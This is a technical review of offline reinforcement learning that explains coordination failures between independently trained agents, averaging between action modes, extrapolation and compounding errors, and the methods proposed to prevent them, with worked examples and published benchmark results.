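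Matsunaga and colleagues instead explain this by saying that each player assumes its partner picks A with probability ⅔, as in the log. That works in the ordinary XOR game, where B would then earn ⅔ and A would earn ⅓. It does not quite explain the penalty game, because a player who made that assumption and knew the penalty would expect B to earn ⅔ − 2 × ⅓ = 0 and would prefer A. The absence of BB records is essential because neither player can learn that B is risky without them.

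Adding BB to the log changes the averages to ½ for A and −½ for B, so both players should choose A and earn 0. OMAR also earned 0 in Liu and colleagues' test. When the log contains only AB and BA, both averages are 1, so they cannot explain why OMAR succeeded on that log in both studies.

### Is the factorised policy to blame?

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that value decomposition fails in the XOR game for every method that satisfies the "individual-global-max" principle, which requires the best joint action to consist of each agent's individually best action. If either player has a single best action, every optimal joint action must include it, but AB and BA are both optimal and give each player different actions. If neither player has a single best action, all four joint actions must be equally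 good, which is also false. Fu and colleagues fitted three well-known methods of this type to the game's rewards, and none reached zero error.

Methods that cannot represent the rewards can still lead to good actions. When Fu and colleagues let the same methods explore the game and learn from their own recent choices, all three learned a value close to 1 for one of the two good joint actions. The values for other joint actions could be badly wrong, but the players had found one that worked. Players learning from a fixed log cannot try a joint action and observe its reward.

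Fu and colleagues also prove that fully independent policies can learn to play the game optimally by policy gradient, which adjusts each policy in the direction that raises the expected reward. If p₁ and p₂ are the players' probabilities of picking A, the expected reward is

p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

and its slope with respect to p₁ is 1 − 2p₂. If player 2 leans even slightly towards A, player 1 gains by moving towards B, which in turn gives player 2 a reason to lean further towards A. The even split, where weighted cloning ends up, is an unstable balance point that any small difference upsets. Cloning has no such feedback, because each player is pulled towards a fixed frequency in the log, whatever the other player does.

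The proof requires the players to have separate policies. If they share one policy and can't tell which player they are, the expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds ½. When the players have separate policies, factorised policies are good enough for this game.

Fu and colleagues extend the game to four players with four actions each, where the team scores only if all four players choose different actions. Of the 256 joint actions, 24 succeed, and independent policy gradient converged to one of them. If weighted cloning were trained on a dataset containing all 24 in equal proportions, each player would choose uniformly at random, and the team would succeed 9.4% of the time.

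### Best responses to old data

Policy gradient succeeded in the XOR game because each player responded to the other's current policy. Many offline methods have each agent respond to its partners' recorded actions instead. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek et al., 2024) calls this "best response under data" and studies it in two-player games. One player chooses a number x, the other chooses a number y, and the reward is a polynomial in x and y.

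In the simplest game with any interaction that Tilbury and colleagues study, the reward is xy, so the players should choose numbers with the same sign. The correct gradient for x is the current value of y, and vice versa. Best response to data replaces these current values with their averages in the dataset. They drew the logged actions uniformly between −1 and 1, and the averages were −0.02 for x and 0.04 for y. These small averages made x increase and y decrease from all three starting points they tried, towards the region where the reward is most negative.

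More varied data can make matters worse. In the Twin Peaks game the reward is

−A(x² + y²) − B(xy)² + Cxy

With the values they plot (A = 1, B = 4, C = 5), it has two equally high peaks, one with both numbers at about 0.61 and the other with both at about −0.61. If m is the average recorded action of the partner and σ is its standard deviation, learning converges to

Cm / (2A + 2B(m² + σ²))

for each player. If the log is centred on zero, both players end up at zero, in the dip between the peaks, however large or varied the log is. If it is centred exactly on one peak, they reach that peak only when σ = 0. With σ = 1, the formula puts them at about 0.24, where the reward is 0.15 instead of the 0.56 available at the peak.

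Here the log can cover all the relevant actions, and the players know the reward function exactly, so neither missing data nor bad value estimates can be the cause. *CODA* (2026) repeats the analysis and also concludes that coordination is "not purely a coverage issue". Tilbury and colleagues prioritised recorded joint actions close to the players' current ones, so that the partner's recorded action resembles its current one. With this change, the players learned the correct solution from logs centred on a peak, at every spread tested.

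Best response under data fails for a different reason than weighted cloning does. It changes each player's behaviour while assuming that the other player will keep acting as recorded in the data. A method that avoids one of these errors can still make the other.

### How common are ties?

Tilbury and colleagues acknowledge that their games have no states, include only two players and use a known reward. The XOR game has the same limits, and its designers also chose the tie, the contents of the log and the penalty for failure. Researchers can use it to prove that a method fails under those conditions, but the 25% probability of BB does not estimate how often robots would collide.

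That would require knowing how often real tasks have equally good joint actions that work badly when mixed, and how evenly real logs are split between them. Researchers disagree even about how multimodal the standard test tasks are. Fu and colleagues call simulated football and the combat game StarCraft "intuitively multi-modal", because professional teams and players win with different styles. Liu and colleagues write that StarCraft II does not have a highly multimodal reward landscape, and that its agents have nearly identical local objectives, which suits value decomposition. Neither paper counts the modes. Both may be right, since a game can allow many winning styles while any one log contains mostly one of them, and weighted cloning can mix only the modes in its log.

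## One agent with continuous actions: averaging between good choices

A single agent can fail in a related way when its actions are continuous values, such as steering angles. This happens when the data contain several separate clusters of good actions but the policy can represent only one.

Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle that it can pass on either side. An action of −1 steers left, +1 steers right, and 0 goes straight into the obstacle. The good recorded actions form two clusters of equal weight, centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A common policy for continuous actions is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ that a neural network computes from the state. At the obstacle, weighted cloning becomes

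maximise over m and σ: Σ wᵢ · [−log σ − (aᵢ − m)²/(2σ²)]

where wᵢ is the weight of the recorded action aᵢ. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the weighted mean and the weighted variance of the data:

m = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, σ² = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − m)² / Σ wᵢ

The two clusters cancel, so the mean is 0. Each cluster's centre lies 1 away from the mean, so the variance is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01 and the standard deviation is about 1.005.

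A robot that always takes the mean action therefore drives into the obstacle, although the log contains no such action. Sampling from the Gaussian is not much better, because about 71% of samples lie more than 0.3 from both cluster centres (51% between the clusters and 20% beyond them), compared with 0.3% of the recorded actions.

Park and colleagues write that advantage-weighted regression always learns actions within the convex hull of the recorded actions, meaning the region they span. That holds for the mean action, but it doesn't prevent an out-of-distribution action here, because 0 is within the hull, midway between −1 and +1.

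Unequal weights help less than one might expect. The table shows the fitted Gaussian as the weight shifts towards steering right.

| Share of weight on the +1 cluster | Mean | Standard deviation | Samples more than 0.3 from both centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.005 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.61 | 63% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3% |

The variance depends on squared distances, so even 1% of the weight on the far cluster more than doubles the standard deviation. If the log splits evenly between the two sides, reaching 99% requires a temperature below the value gap divided by 4.6. The mean recovers sooner than the spread does, so a robot that takes the mean action is safer than one that samples. (Minimising the reverse divergence would instead settle on one cluster, as it does for independent policies.)

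### Two separate restrictions

This failure occurs because the policy has a single peak, whereas the one in the XOR game occurred because the agents chose independently. Both failures can occur when two robots drive towards each other and each can swerve to its own left (−1) or its own right (+1). They pass safely if both swerve left or both swerve right. The good joint actions form two equal clusters at (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), again with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The table shows the share of sampled joint actions that are within 0.3 of the same cluster's centre in both coordinates, assuming that each kind of policy fits the data as well as it can.

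| | One peak (Gaussian) | Several peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Robots choose independently | 4% | 50% |
| Robots' choices can depend on each other | 24% | 99% |

A joint Gaussian captures the coordination almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two actions, but it often sends both robots nearly straight ahead. Two flexible independent policies make each robot swerve decisively, but the robots collide half the time because their choices aren't coordinated.

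Giving each agent a more flexible policy therefore prevents the averaging but not the coordination failure. In the XOR game, the extra flexibility would make no difference because each player's policy could already represent any mixture of A and B.

The same distinction applies to a single agent whose action has several coordinates, such as the joints of a robot arm. A Gaussian without correlations draws each coordinate independently, and so does a flexible policy that predicts the coordinates separately.

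### Imitating only the best cluster

One remedy keeps the Gaussian policy and changes the data it fits. In *Learning on One Mode*, Wang, Jin and Montana (2024) fit a mixture of Gaussians to the recorded actions in each state. They score each component by the average Q-value of actions drawn from it, keep only the best, and apply weighted cloning to actions drawn from that component. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy, given exact values.

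To test the idea, the researchers built three simulated robot-arm tasks with four goals in different directions. One goal earned a reward of 2 and the others earned 1. Each dataset held four million expert transitions, with trajectories from the same state to all four goals. Average scores were as follows.

| Method | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, one Gaussian | 14.3 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
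| Plain cloning, mixture of Gaussians | 17.1 | 18.9 | 8.1 |
| Weighted cloning, one Gaussian (AWAC) | 32.4 | 26.8 | 22.7 |
| Weighted cloning, flexible network (GAN) | 42.3 | 41.2 | 29.2 |
| Weighted cloning, flexible network (VAE) | 40.8 | 41.8 | 30.5 |
| Learning on One Mode | 47.2 | 44.3 | 34.2 |

Plain cloning averaged the four directions. AWAC found the best direction, but Wang and colleagues note that it also tended to generate out-of-distribution actions. We would expect this from the steering example when a little weight remains on the other clusters.

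Weighting raised the score more than adding peaks did. A mixture that represented all four directions without weighting them scored well below AWAC's single Gaussian, because three of the four goals were worth half as much as the fourth. The paper's headline improvement of 53% matches the average gain over AWAC. The gain over the better of the two flexible weighted networks is only about 10%, so most of the benefit comes from separating the clusters and does not require committing to one.

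The method also needs a suitable number of components. If there are too few, a single component covers several clusters and the policy averages between them again. If there are too many, each component is so narrow that the policy has almost nothing to choose between.

### Policies with several peaks

Diffusion and flow policies can represent several clusters. Both turn random noise into an action in a series of small steps. To train a flow policy, one draws noise z and a recorded action a, blends them as (1 − t)z + ta for a random t between 0 and 1, and trains a network to predict the direction a − z from the blend. Advantage weights are easy to add. *OGPO* tests a version that draws actions from a reference policy and multiplies the squared error on each action by a weight based on that action's advantage.

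*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) studies how well such policies keep the clusters apart. The paper defines a state as multimodal if the expert's actions there all fall into two or more sets separated by a gap of at least Δ > 0. If we trim the few outlying actions from the steering example, the sets are the intervals from −1.3 to −0.7 and from 0.7 to 1.3, and Δ is 1.4.

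Noise has no such gap. If the action changes continuously as the noise changes, some noise values must produce actions between the sets, which the paper calls a bridge. The policy can make the bridge unlikely only by crossing it quickly. Let L be the most that the action can change per unit of noise, B the probability of an action outside every set, and N the number of sets that each receive a probability above τ. Datres and colleagues prove that

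L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of its cumulative distribution. In the steering example, with more than 40% of the probability on each side, the right-hand side is about 0.27. Keeping in-between actions to 1% therefore requires L to be at least 27, while a policy for one cluster alone needs only 0.1. Techniques that stabilise training by keeping the network smooth push in the wrong direction.

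The researchers tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. Each policy saw one image and had to output the whole path at once. A network trained to output a single path averaged the routes and never succeeded. A flow policy succeeded 94% and 91% of the time on the two easier tasks, but only 44% and 49% on the tasks with 16 routes, even though it found nearly every route at least once. When the researchers gradually changed the noise input from a value that gave one valid route to a value that gave another, about half of the intermediate values gave invalid paths on the 16-route tasks, compared with almost none on the easier tasks.

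Some other policies learn a hidden code that specifies which kind of action to take. Training usually penalises the code's distribution for depending on the recorded action. If the penalty is too strong, the code no longer contains any information about the route, and the policy averages between routes again. On the four-route task, success fell from 94% at a penalty weight of 0.01 to 73% at 0.02 and zero at 0.04. Datres and colleagues point out that ACT, a widely used policy of this type, has a default weight of 10.

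They also tested a physical surgical robot that had to grasp artificial bowel tissue on either side of a forbidden region. The 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the two sides. The single-output network grasped the forbidden region in all 20 trials, while a flow policy succeeded in 19. One of the hidden-code policies succeeded in 17 even though it had collapsed to choosing only one side, so the robot didn't need to preserve both choices as long as it didn't average them.

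All of these policies learned by plain imitation. *Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (Shon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds learned values. Its method, OptiFlow, trains a slow flow policy by weighted cloning and then trains a faster one-step policy to imitate it. For each state, OptiFlow draws 64 actions from the slow policy and 16 from the fast one. It matches the two sets by distance, giving more of the matches to slow-policy actions with higher learned values, and then moves each fast-policy action towards its match. Matching by distance avoids the averaging that can occur when both policies must turn the same noise into the same action.

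In a one-step test, two clusters of actions had rewards of up to 20, and a band between them had rewards of up to 10. OptiFlow kept both clusters. FQL, an earlier flow method, chose them too rarely when its training emphasised the data, and chose actions outside the data when its training emphasised learned values. A Gaussian policy trained to maximise learned values also chose actions outside the data and captured only part of the structure.

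The four-goal test checked whether the method could cope with unbalanced data. A point moved on a plane with equally good goals to the right, left, top and bottom. Shon and colleagues collected 100,000 random transitions and deleted 80% of those on one side of a diagonal. Of the 55,044 that remained, 35.4% headed left and 34.7% up, but only 16.2% headed right and 13.7% down. A variant of OptiFlow whose slow policy was trained by plain behaviour cloning reached all four goals in balanced proportions and had the highest return. FQL could cover more goals only at a lower return.

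That balance is surprising, since exponential weights preserve the ratio between equally good actions in the data. It probably comes from some other part of the matching procedure, but the test does not isolate which. In both tests, the evidence on coverage is mainly plots of the learned actions. The tests show that a policy can avoid averaging, but they provide no evidence about coordination because each involves only one agent.

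### Other weaknesses of weighted cloning

The training objective, as well as the policy's shape, can limit weighted cloning. Park and colleagues compared weighted cloning with following the gradient of the Q-function, keeping the value function the same. On a simulated walker with data from exploratory policies, weighted cloning scored 99 and the gradient method 191. On a standard hopping task, the scores were 53 and 52. Park and colleagues advise against using weighted cloning at all.

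Besides the convex-hull limit, they blame an effective loss of data, because a few heavily weighted records can dominate and the policy overfits them. A record with weight e¹⁰, for example, counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². They also note that every weight is positive, so cloning raises the probability of poor actions as well as good ones. A very flexible policy can avoid averaging, but if every state in the log is unique, it can also memorise each recorded action regardless of its weight and so lose the benefit of weighting.

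The gradient method doesn't reliably prevent averaging either. In the steering example, it would push the mean towards one side only if the Q-function were lower at 0 than at −1 and +1. The log contains no actions near 0, so a smooth Q-function could easily be as high for driving straight ahead as for steering round the obstacle.

Much of the work since then has combined flow policies with other ways of using values. *Value Flows* (2025) trains a flow policy to clone the recorded actions, samples several candidates from it and picks the one with the highest Q-value. *DeFlow* (2026) compares its method with Gaussian policies and four flow-based policies, including a flow version of AWAC. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) uses eight baselines from earlier work, only one of which is a Gaussian policy.

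### Why a single peak is often enough

Despite this, Gaussian policies often do well on standard tasks. The results compiled by Shon and colleagues cover D4RL, a long-established collection of offline datasets, and the newer OGBench. The average scores below compare complete methods, which also differ in how they learn values, so they do not isolate the effect of the policy's shape.

| Method | Policy and extraction | OGBench (non-visual) | D4RL maze tasks | D4RL robot-hand tasks |
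|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | Gaussian, weighted cloning | 16.5 | 58.4 | 53.5 |
| ReBRAC | Gaussian, value gradient | 28.8 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| FQL | Flow, value gradient | 39.0 | 82.3 | 50.7 |
| OptiFlow | Flow, weighted matching | 48.3 | 86.6 | 50.5 |

On the robot-hand tasks, both Gaussian methods beat both flow methods. On OGBench, the flow methods did much better, but there was also a large gap between the two Gaussian methods.

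Wang and colleagues report similarly mixed results. Across 15 D4RL datasets for simulated running and hopping robots, AWAC averages 80, about the same as well-known methods that don't use weighted cloning, while Learning on One Mode averages 92. For two of the three robots, the advantage grows with the variety in the data, from about 3 points on data from a single policy to 15 on data pooled from many. For the hopping robot, it shrinks from 41 points on single-policy data to 2 on pooled data, and averaging between clusters can't easily explain the 41-point gain.

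*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, comparing flow policies with single-output networks on 28 imitation benchmarks. A single-output network trained on squared error learns the mean action, so it should fail wherever good actions form separate clusters. Earlier comparisons had often given the flow policies better architectures. With identical architectures, flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly those requiring high precision.

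They then examined situations where the flow policy's actions seemed most likely to form two clusters, such as pushing a T-shaped block from a position where left and right are equivalent. The actions formed a single cluster. If there had been two well-separated clusters, averaging should have failed badly, but replacing each action with the average of 64 samples lowered success only from 97% to 95% on the block-pushing task and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

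Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. An observation with many dimensions almost never recurs, so the log rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The network can learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one without averaging the two. But they do not rule out hidden multimodality. When they replaced the human demonstrations with data from a deterministic policy, the flow policy's advantage on their test fell from 20 percentage points to 8.

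Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes in robot datasets by grouping the actions that followed similar states. For action sequences of 10 steps, they found an average of 1.07 modes per state in the block-pushing data and 1.14 in a kitchen task, both of which researchers had used to test multimodal policies. The surgical data averaged 1.47 modes, or 2.27 for sequences of 30 steps. Single-output networks were still competitive on most of the simulated tasks but failed completely on the surgical one.

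These results are good evidence that averaging is not the main problem on common single-agent benchmarks. But an average close to one can hide a few states with a real choice between actions, and Datres and colleagues note that ambiguity may be concentrated at branching points. If a robot meets one obstacle in a thousand steps, its log is nearly unimodal, but it still needs to take the right action at the obstacle. Most of these benchmarks also use demonstrations of a single task, whereas weighted cloning is meant for pooled data of mixed quality.

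Sparse data gives less protection when observations are simple. In the simulated warehouse, each robot sees so little of the floor that the same observation recurs often, and the log can easily contain different actions for it. A policy that chooses among a few discrete commands cannot average them into a new one, so the remaining danger is poor coordination between robots.

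## From an unseen action to unsafe behaviour

With independently fitted policies, the two robots at the warehouse crossing collide on a quarter of attempts, both wait on another quarter, and cross successfully on the rest. After a wait they face the same choice again, so the chance that they eventually collide is ¼ / (¼ + ½), or one in three.

Going together and waiting together are both out-of-distribution, but only going together is dangerous. An action is out-of-distribution if it has little or no support in the data, and unsafe if it can cause harm. An unseen action may be harmless, or better than anything in the log, and a recorded action may be harmful, for example if the log includes reckless driving and the reward counts only deliveries. Still, harm is harder to predict and prevent when actions are out-of-distribution, both while the policy is learning and when it runs.

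### Overestimated values during training

Many methods learn a Q-function by moving Q(s,a) towards a target computed from the recorded reward and the next state:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

The target uses the Q-function's own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping. The maximum covers every possible action in the next state, but the log contains results for only some of them. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values a Q-function can assign to unseen actions.

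Estimates can be too high or too low because of such errors, but taking the maximum favours overestimates. Suppose all 25 joint actions of two robots have the same true value, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then about 2 too high on average. With ten robots and nearly ten million joint actions, it is about 5.3 too high.

Bootstrapping then spreads the error to recorded actions. Suppose a state has one recorded action, which earns a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, its true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the network always rates some unseen action 10% higher than the recorded one, the maximum picks the unseen action, and the recorded action's value must satisfy

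Q = 1 + 0.9 × 1.1 × Q

which gives Q = 100, ten times the true value. With a 20% overestimate, the multiplier is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the estimate grows without limit.

Live trial and error would soon correct the overrated value, but an offline learner never tries the action.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a standard method that trains a policy to choose actions with high Q-values. In one test, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In two other tests, a DDPG agent learned from a million steps by a trained expert or a million steps of deliberately varied behaviour. Both times, it did worse than the policy that collected the data. In all three tests, the value estimates of the agent that didn't collect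 the data were unstable or diverged.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found a similar gap between predicted and actual performance. They trained another standard method on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The estimated values were large and positive, but the actual returns were negative, and more data did not fix this. Yet ordinary methods often did well on data from a random policy. Kumar and colleagues think this is because random data include every kind of action, whereas expert data contain few examples of mistakes.

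The problem also occurred with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested the methods of the time on several Atari games, using data from a single policy, and found that they did worse than that policy. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because most later offline methods include some defence against extrapolation error.

### Compounding errors when the policy runs

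A policy can also fail because one unusual action leads to a state that the log doesn't cover. The policy wasn't trained on what to do there, so further mistakes become more likely. This compounding error can occur even if every learned value is accurate.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

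J(π) ≤ J(expert) + ε · T²

where J is the expected total cost over T steps. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by any given step is at most εT, and after a mistake it could pay the full cost of 1 at every step. Adding this up over T steps gives εT².

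With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 10. If the first mistake leaves a robot stuck in a state that costs 1 per step, the expected cost is about 4.9. If each mistake costs 1 and the robot recovers at once, the expected cost is 0.1. The expected cost therefore depends on the robot's ability to recover as well as its error rate. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. But here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner visits, which an offline learner can't measure because it can't run its policy during training.

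For discounted tasks, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) bounds the difference in value by 2R/(1−γ)² times the average mismatch (total variation distance) between the two policies in the expert's states, where R is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000R. The values of two policies can't differ by more than 200R, so the bound is useful only if the average mismatch is below 1%. Independent policies have a mismatch of ½ at an evenly split crossing. If the target policy spends 2% of its time at such crossings, the bound is at least 200R, and more data won't improve it.

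The loss does not always grow quadratically with the length of the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the log-probability objective, which weighted cloning also uses. It proves that the loss grows only linearly if the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step, and the set of policies that the learner can represent includes the expert's. If the total reward also has a fixed range, the loss need not grow at all. In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not worsen the learner's relative performance. If the expert is stochastic, however, quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

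Weighted cloning of a coordinated mixture violates two of these conditions, because the target is random and independent policies cannot represent it. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases where the learner cannot represent its target. In these cases, some available policy stays close to the target over the whole task, but the policy that maximises log-probability drifts further away as the task gets longer. These worst-case examples show that the guarantee no longer applies, but they do not show that every team of robots will drift.

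The problem can be much worse when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system naturally damps small disturbances and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Imitating the expert closely enough to match the data makes at least one of the systems unstable. The result covers any offline method, including offline reinforcement learning, that produces a smooth policy with at most a fixed amount of random noise. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

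The researchers also found that even plain cloning succeeded when the expert data was varied enough, and that diffusion policies that committed to several actions at a time did better than a single-output network. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both approaches, on the grounds that a different learning procedure alone cannot prevent the exponential growth in error.

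Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar states matter on ordinary benchmarks too. Park and colleagues found that a major barrier to better offline reinforcement learning is often the policy's behaviour in states outside the data, rather than in familiar ones.

### Why the possible loss has no limit

Two warehouses could be identical except that a collision scratches the paint in one and injures a worker in the other. If neither log contains a collision, the logs are the same, so any learning algorithm will produce the same policy for both. The policy therefore can't depend on how harmful a collision is, which is why the expected loss in the penalty XOR game grows without limit as the penalty for the unseen joint action increases.

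Any limit on how bad an unseen action can be has to come from an assumption about the world. For instance, if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the discounted return can't fall below −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99. Another option is to assume that similar actions have similar values, which is often reasonable for a small change in a motor's speed but not for a choice between two sides of an obstacle.

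Most experiments on offline learning measure reward in a simulator, and that reward accounts for harm only if the designers included it. The surgical-robot test by Datres and colleagues came closer to measuring harm, but it used artificial tissue and plain imitation, so it does not measure how often offline reinforcement learning harms patients.

### Three defences and what they guarantee

Policy constraints limit the learner to actions like those in the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning takes the maximum in the target only over actions recorded in the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. The proof requires that transitions are deterministic and that the log includes an action taken from every recorded next state, unless the task ends there. If transitions are random, their frequencies in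 the log must also match the true probabilities, which could require unlimited data.

Their practical method, BCQ, trains a network to generate actions like the recorded ones, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest Q-value. It matched or beat the behaviour policy in all their tests. Kumar and colleagues argue that staying close to the recorded frequencies is too strict, since a policy that has to resemble random behaviour will act almost at random. Their method, BEAR, allows any action that is reasonably common in the data, without requiring the policy to match how often each action occurs. They prove an error bound with two main terms. One grows as the allowed policies move away from the data, and the other grows if the constraint excludes good policies. Loosening the constraint shrinks the second term but increases the first.

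Pessimistic methods allow unseen actions but lower their estimated values. Some add a penalty to the training objective. Others train several Q-functions and lower an action's estimated value more when the Q-functions disagree about it. If the resulting estimate is a lower bound on the policy's value, the policy will do at least as well as predicted. But whether it is a lower bound depends on assumptions about the unseen actions, and several Q-functions trained on the same log can all be wrong in the same way.

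In-sample learning, as in implicit Q-learning, removes the first source of error because an unseen action's value never enters a target. The cloning step that follows also trains only on recorded actions.

The guarantee covers only the actions that the algorithm evaluates in training, so the fitted policy can still select unseen actions when it runs. At the crossing, even if in-sample learning gives (go, wait) and (wait, go) exactly the right values and weights, the two fitted policies will choose (go, go) a quarter of the time.

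The learned values do not reflect this failure. In the penalty XOR game with the log {AB, BA}, both recorded joint actions earn 1, so in-sample learning correctly gives the target policy a value of 1, but the fitted team earns an average of 0. Checking each joint action's Q-value before acting would not reliably help, because in-sample training never corrects the values of AA and BB. AWAC can also reintroduce the original problem, because it computes its targets from actions that the fitted policy selects, which may include unseen combinations.

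Policy constraints that apply to each agent separately, like the penalty in BRAC, can also allow (go, go). A constraint on joint actions would exclude it, but the algorithm would then have to consider every combination of the agents' actions.

### Changing a few agents' actions at a time

In value learning, the usual target evaluates a joint action in which every agent follows its new policy. With many agents, this combination is almost certainly missing from the data. *Partial Action Replacement* (Jin and Montana, 2025) proposes a compromise that starts from the recorded joint action and replaces only some agents' actions with ones from their new policies. The Q-function then has to extrapolate less far from the data.

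The simpler method, ICQL-QS, changes one agent's action at a time. The main method, SPaCQL, averages over targets in which one, two or more agents change, up to the whole team. It trains ten Q-functions and gives less weight to targets on which these functions disagree more. Both methods also penalise high values for unseen actions.

The theory assumes a factorised behaviour policy, meaning that the agents acted independently in each state when the data were recorded. If a set S of agents then switches to new policies, the shift in the states that the team visits is at most

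γ/(1 − γ) · Σ TV(πᵢ, μᵢ), summed over the agents i in S

where TV(πᵢ, μᵢ) is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between agent i's new policy and its recorded behaviour. The bound grows linearly with the number of agents that change, although the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially.

Data with several coordinated modes violate the assumption. Jin and Montana extend the bound to this case by adding to the sum a term κ, the largest distance between the recorded joint policy and the product of its marginals. At an evenly split crossing, weighted cloning reproduces each robot's recorded behaviour exactly, so every TV term is zero, but κ is ½. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 9 × ½ = 4.5. The distance it bounds can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information here.

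They also bound the error in the estimated value of the new policy, but the linear term in that bound is unnecessary because the other two terms together already bound the error. One is the largest gap between the new policy's true values and the optimal values, and the other is the largest gap between the optimal values and the learned values. Both are taken over all states and joint actions, including the unseen joint actions whose values are most in doubt.

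Partial replacement also helps less with coordinated data. If the record contains (go, wait) and the algorithm redraws only robot 1's action from its fitted policy, half the time the result is (wait, wait), which is unseen. Redrawing both robots' actions also gives an unseen combination half the time, so partial replacement doesn't reduce the chance of one. It helps more in larger teams. With ten robots and two equally common conventions, redrawing one action gives an unseen combination 50% of the time, compared with 99.8% for redrawing all ten.

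Jin and Montana acknowledge that tightly coordinated data are difficult for their approach, and their results support this. They tested SPaCQL on 16 datasets from three simple team games and a simulated running robot with different agents controlling its joints. It had the highest average score on 10 of them, including all eight of random behaviour or of the mixed experience of a partly trained team. Other methods did better on the four expert datasets. The table shows average normalised scores on World, one of the games. CFCQL is an earlier pessimistic method, and DoF is based on diffusion models.

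| Data | CFCQL | DoF | ICQL-QS | SPaCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.0 | 13.1 | 89.9 | 94.3 |
| Mixed experience | 73.4 | 58.6 | 82.5 | 105.2 |
| Expert | 119.7 | 135.2 | 106.5 | 112.3 |

Changing one agent at a time accounts for most of the improvement over CFCQL on random data, while the weighting over different numbers of agents contributes more on mixed experience. The scores support the claim that partial replacement helps when agents acted independently, but they do not measure how often the final teams chose unseen joint actions.

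Partial replacement also doesn't solve the problem of coordinating the final policies. SPaCQL trains each agent to choose the best action given its partners' recorded actions. Tilbury and colleagues showed that this "best response under data" approach can lead to poor coordination.

### The case against staying entirely within the data

In-sample learning cannot learn the value of a better action just outside the data. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global Moderate Generalization* that this makes it too conservative, especially when actions are continuous and the data don't include the best ones. Their method, OMGMG, deliberately uses some unseen actions near the recorded ones.

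The theorem covers a single small training step on a recorded joint action, which also changes the network's estimates for nearby joint actions. If the network is smooth enough, this change is close to what training directly on the nearby action would have produced, and the error shrinks as the two actions get closer. Because the theorem covers only one step, it does not rule out errors that build up through bootstrapping.

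To control that build-up, OMGMG uses a target that takes a share λ of the next state's value from actions the new policy selects and the rest from in-sample learning. In the earlier example with a 10% overestimate, λ = ½ would reduce the estimated value from 100 to about 18, compared with a true value of 10.

Duan and colleagues compared OMGMG with earlier methods on 12 datasets for simulated robots with continuous actions and 12 for StarCraft II battles with discrete actions. It had the best average result in 21 of the 24 cases, with five random seeds each. Here are some of the results, next to those of two in-sample methods:

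| Task and data | OMIGA | ComaDICE | OMGMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed experience (return) | 2,505 | 2,855 | 4,423 |
| Hopper, expert (return) | 860 | 2,828 | 2,684 |
| Ant, medium quality (return) | 1,418 | 1,425 | 1,428 |
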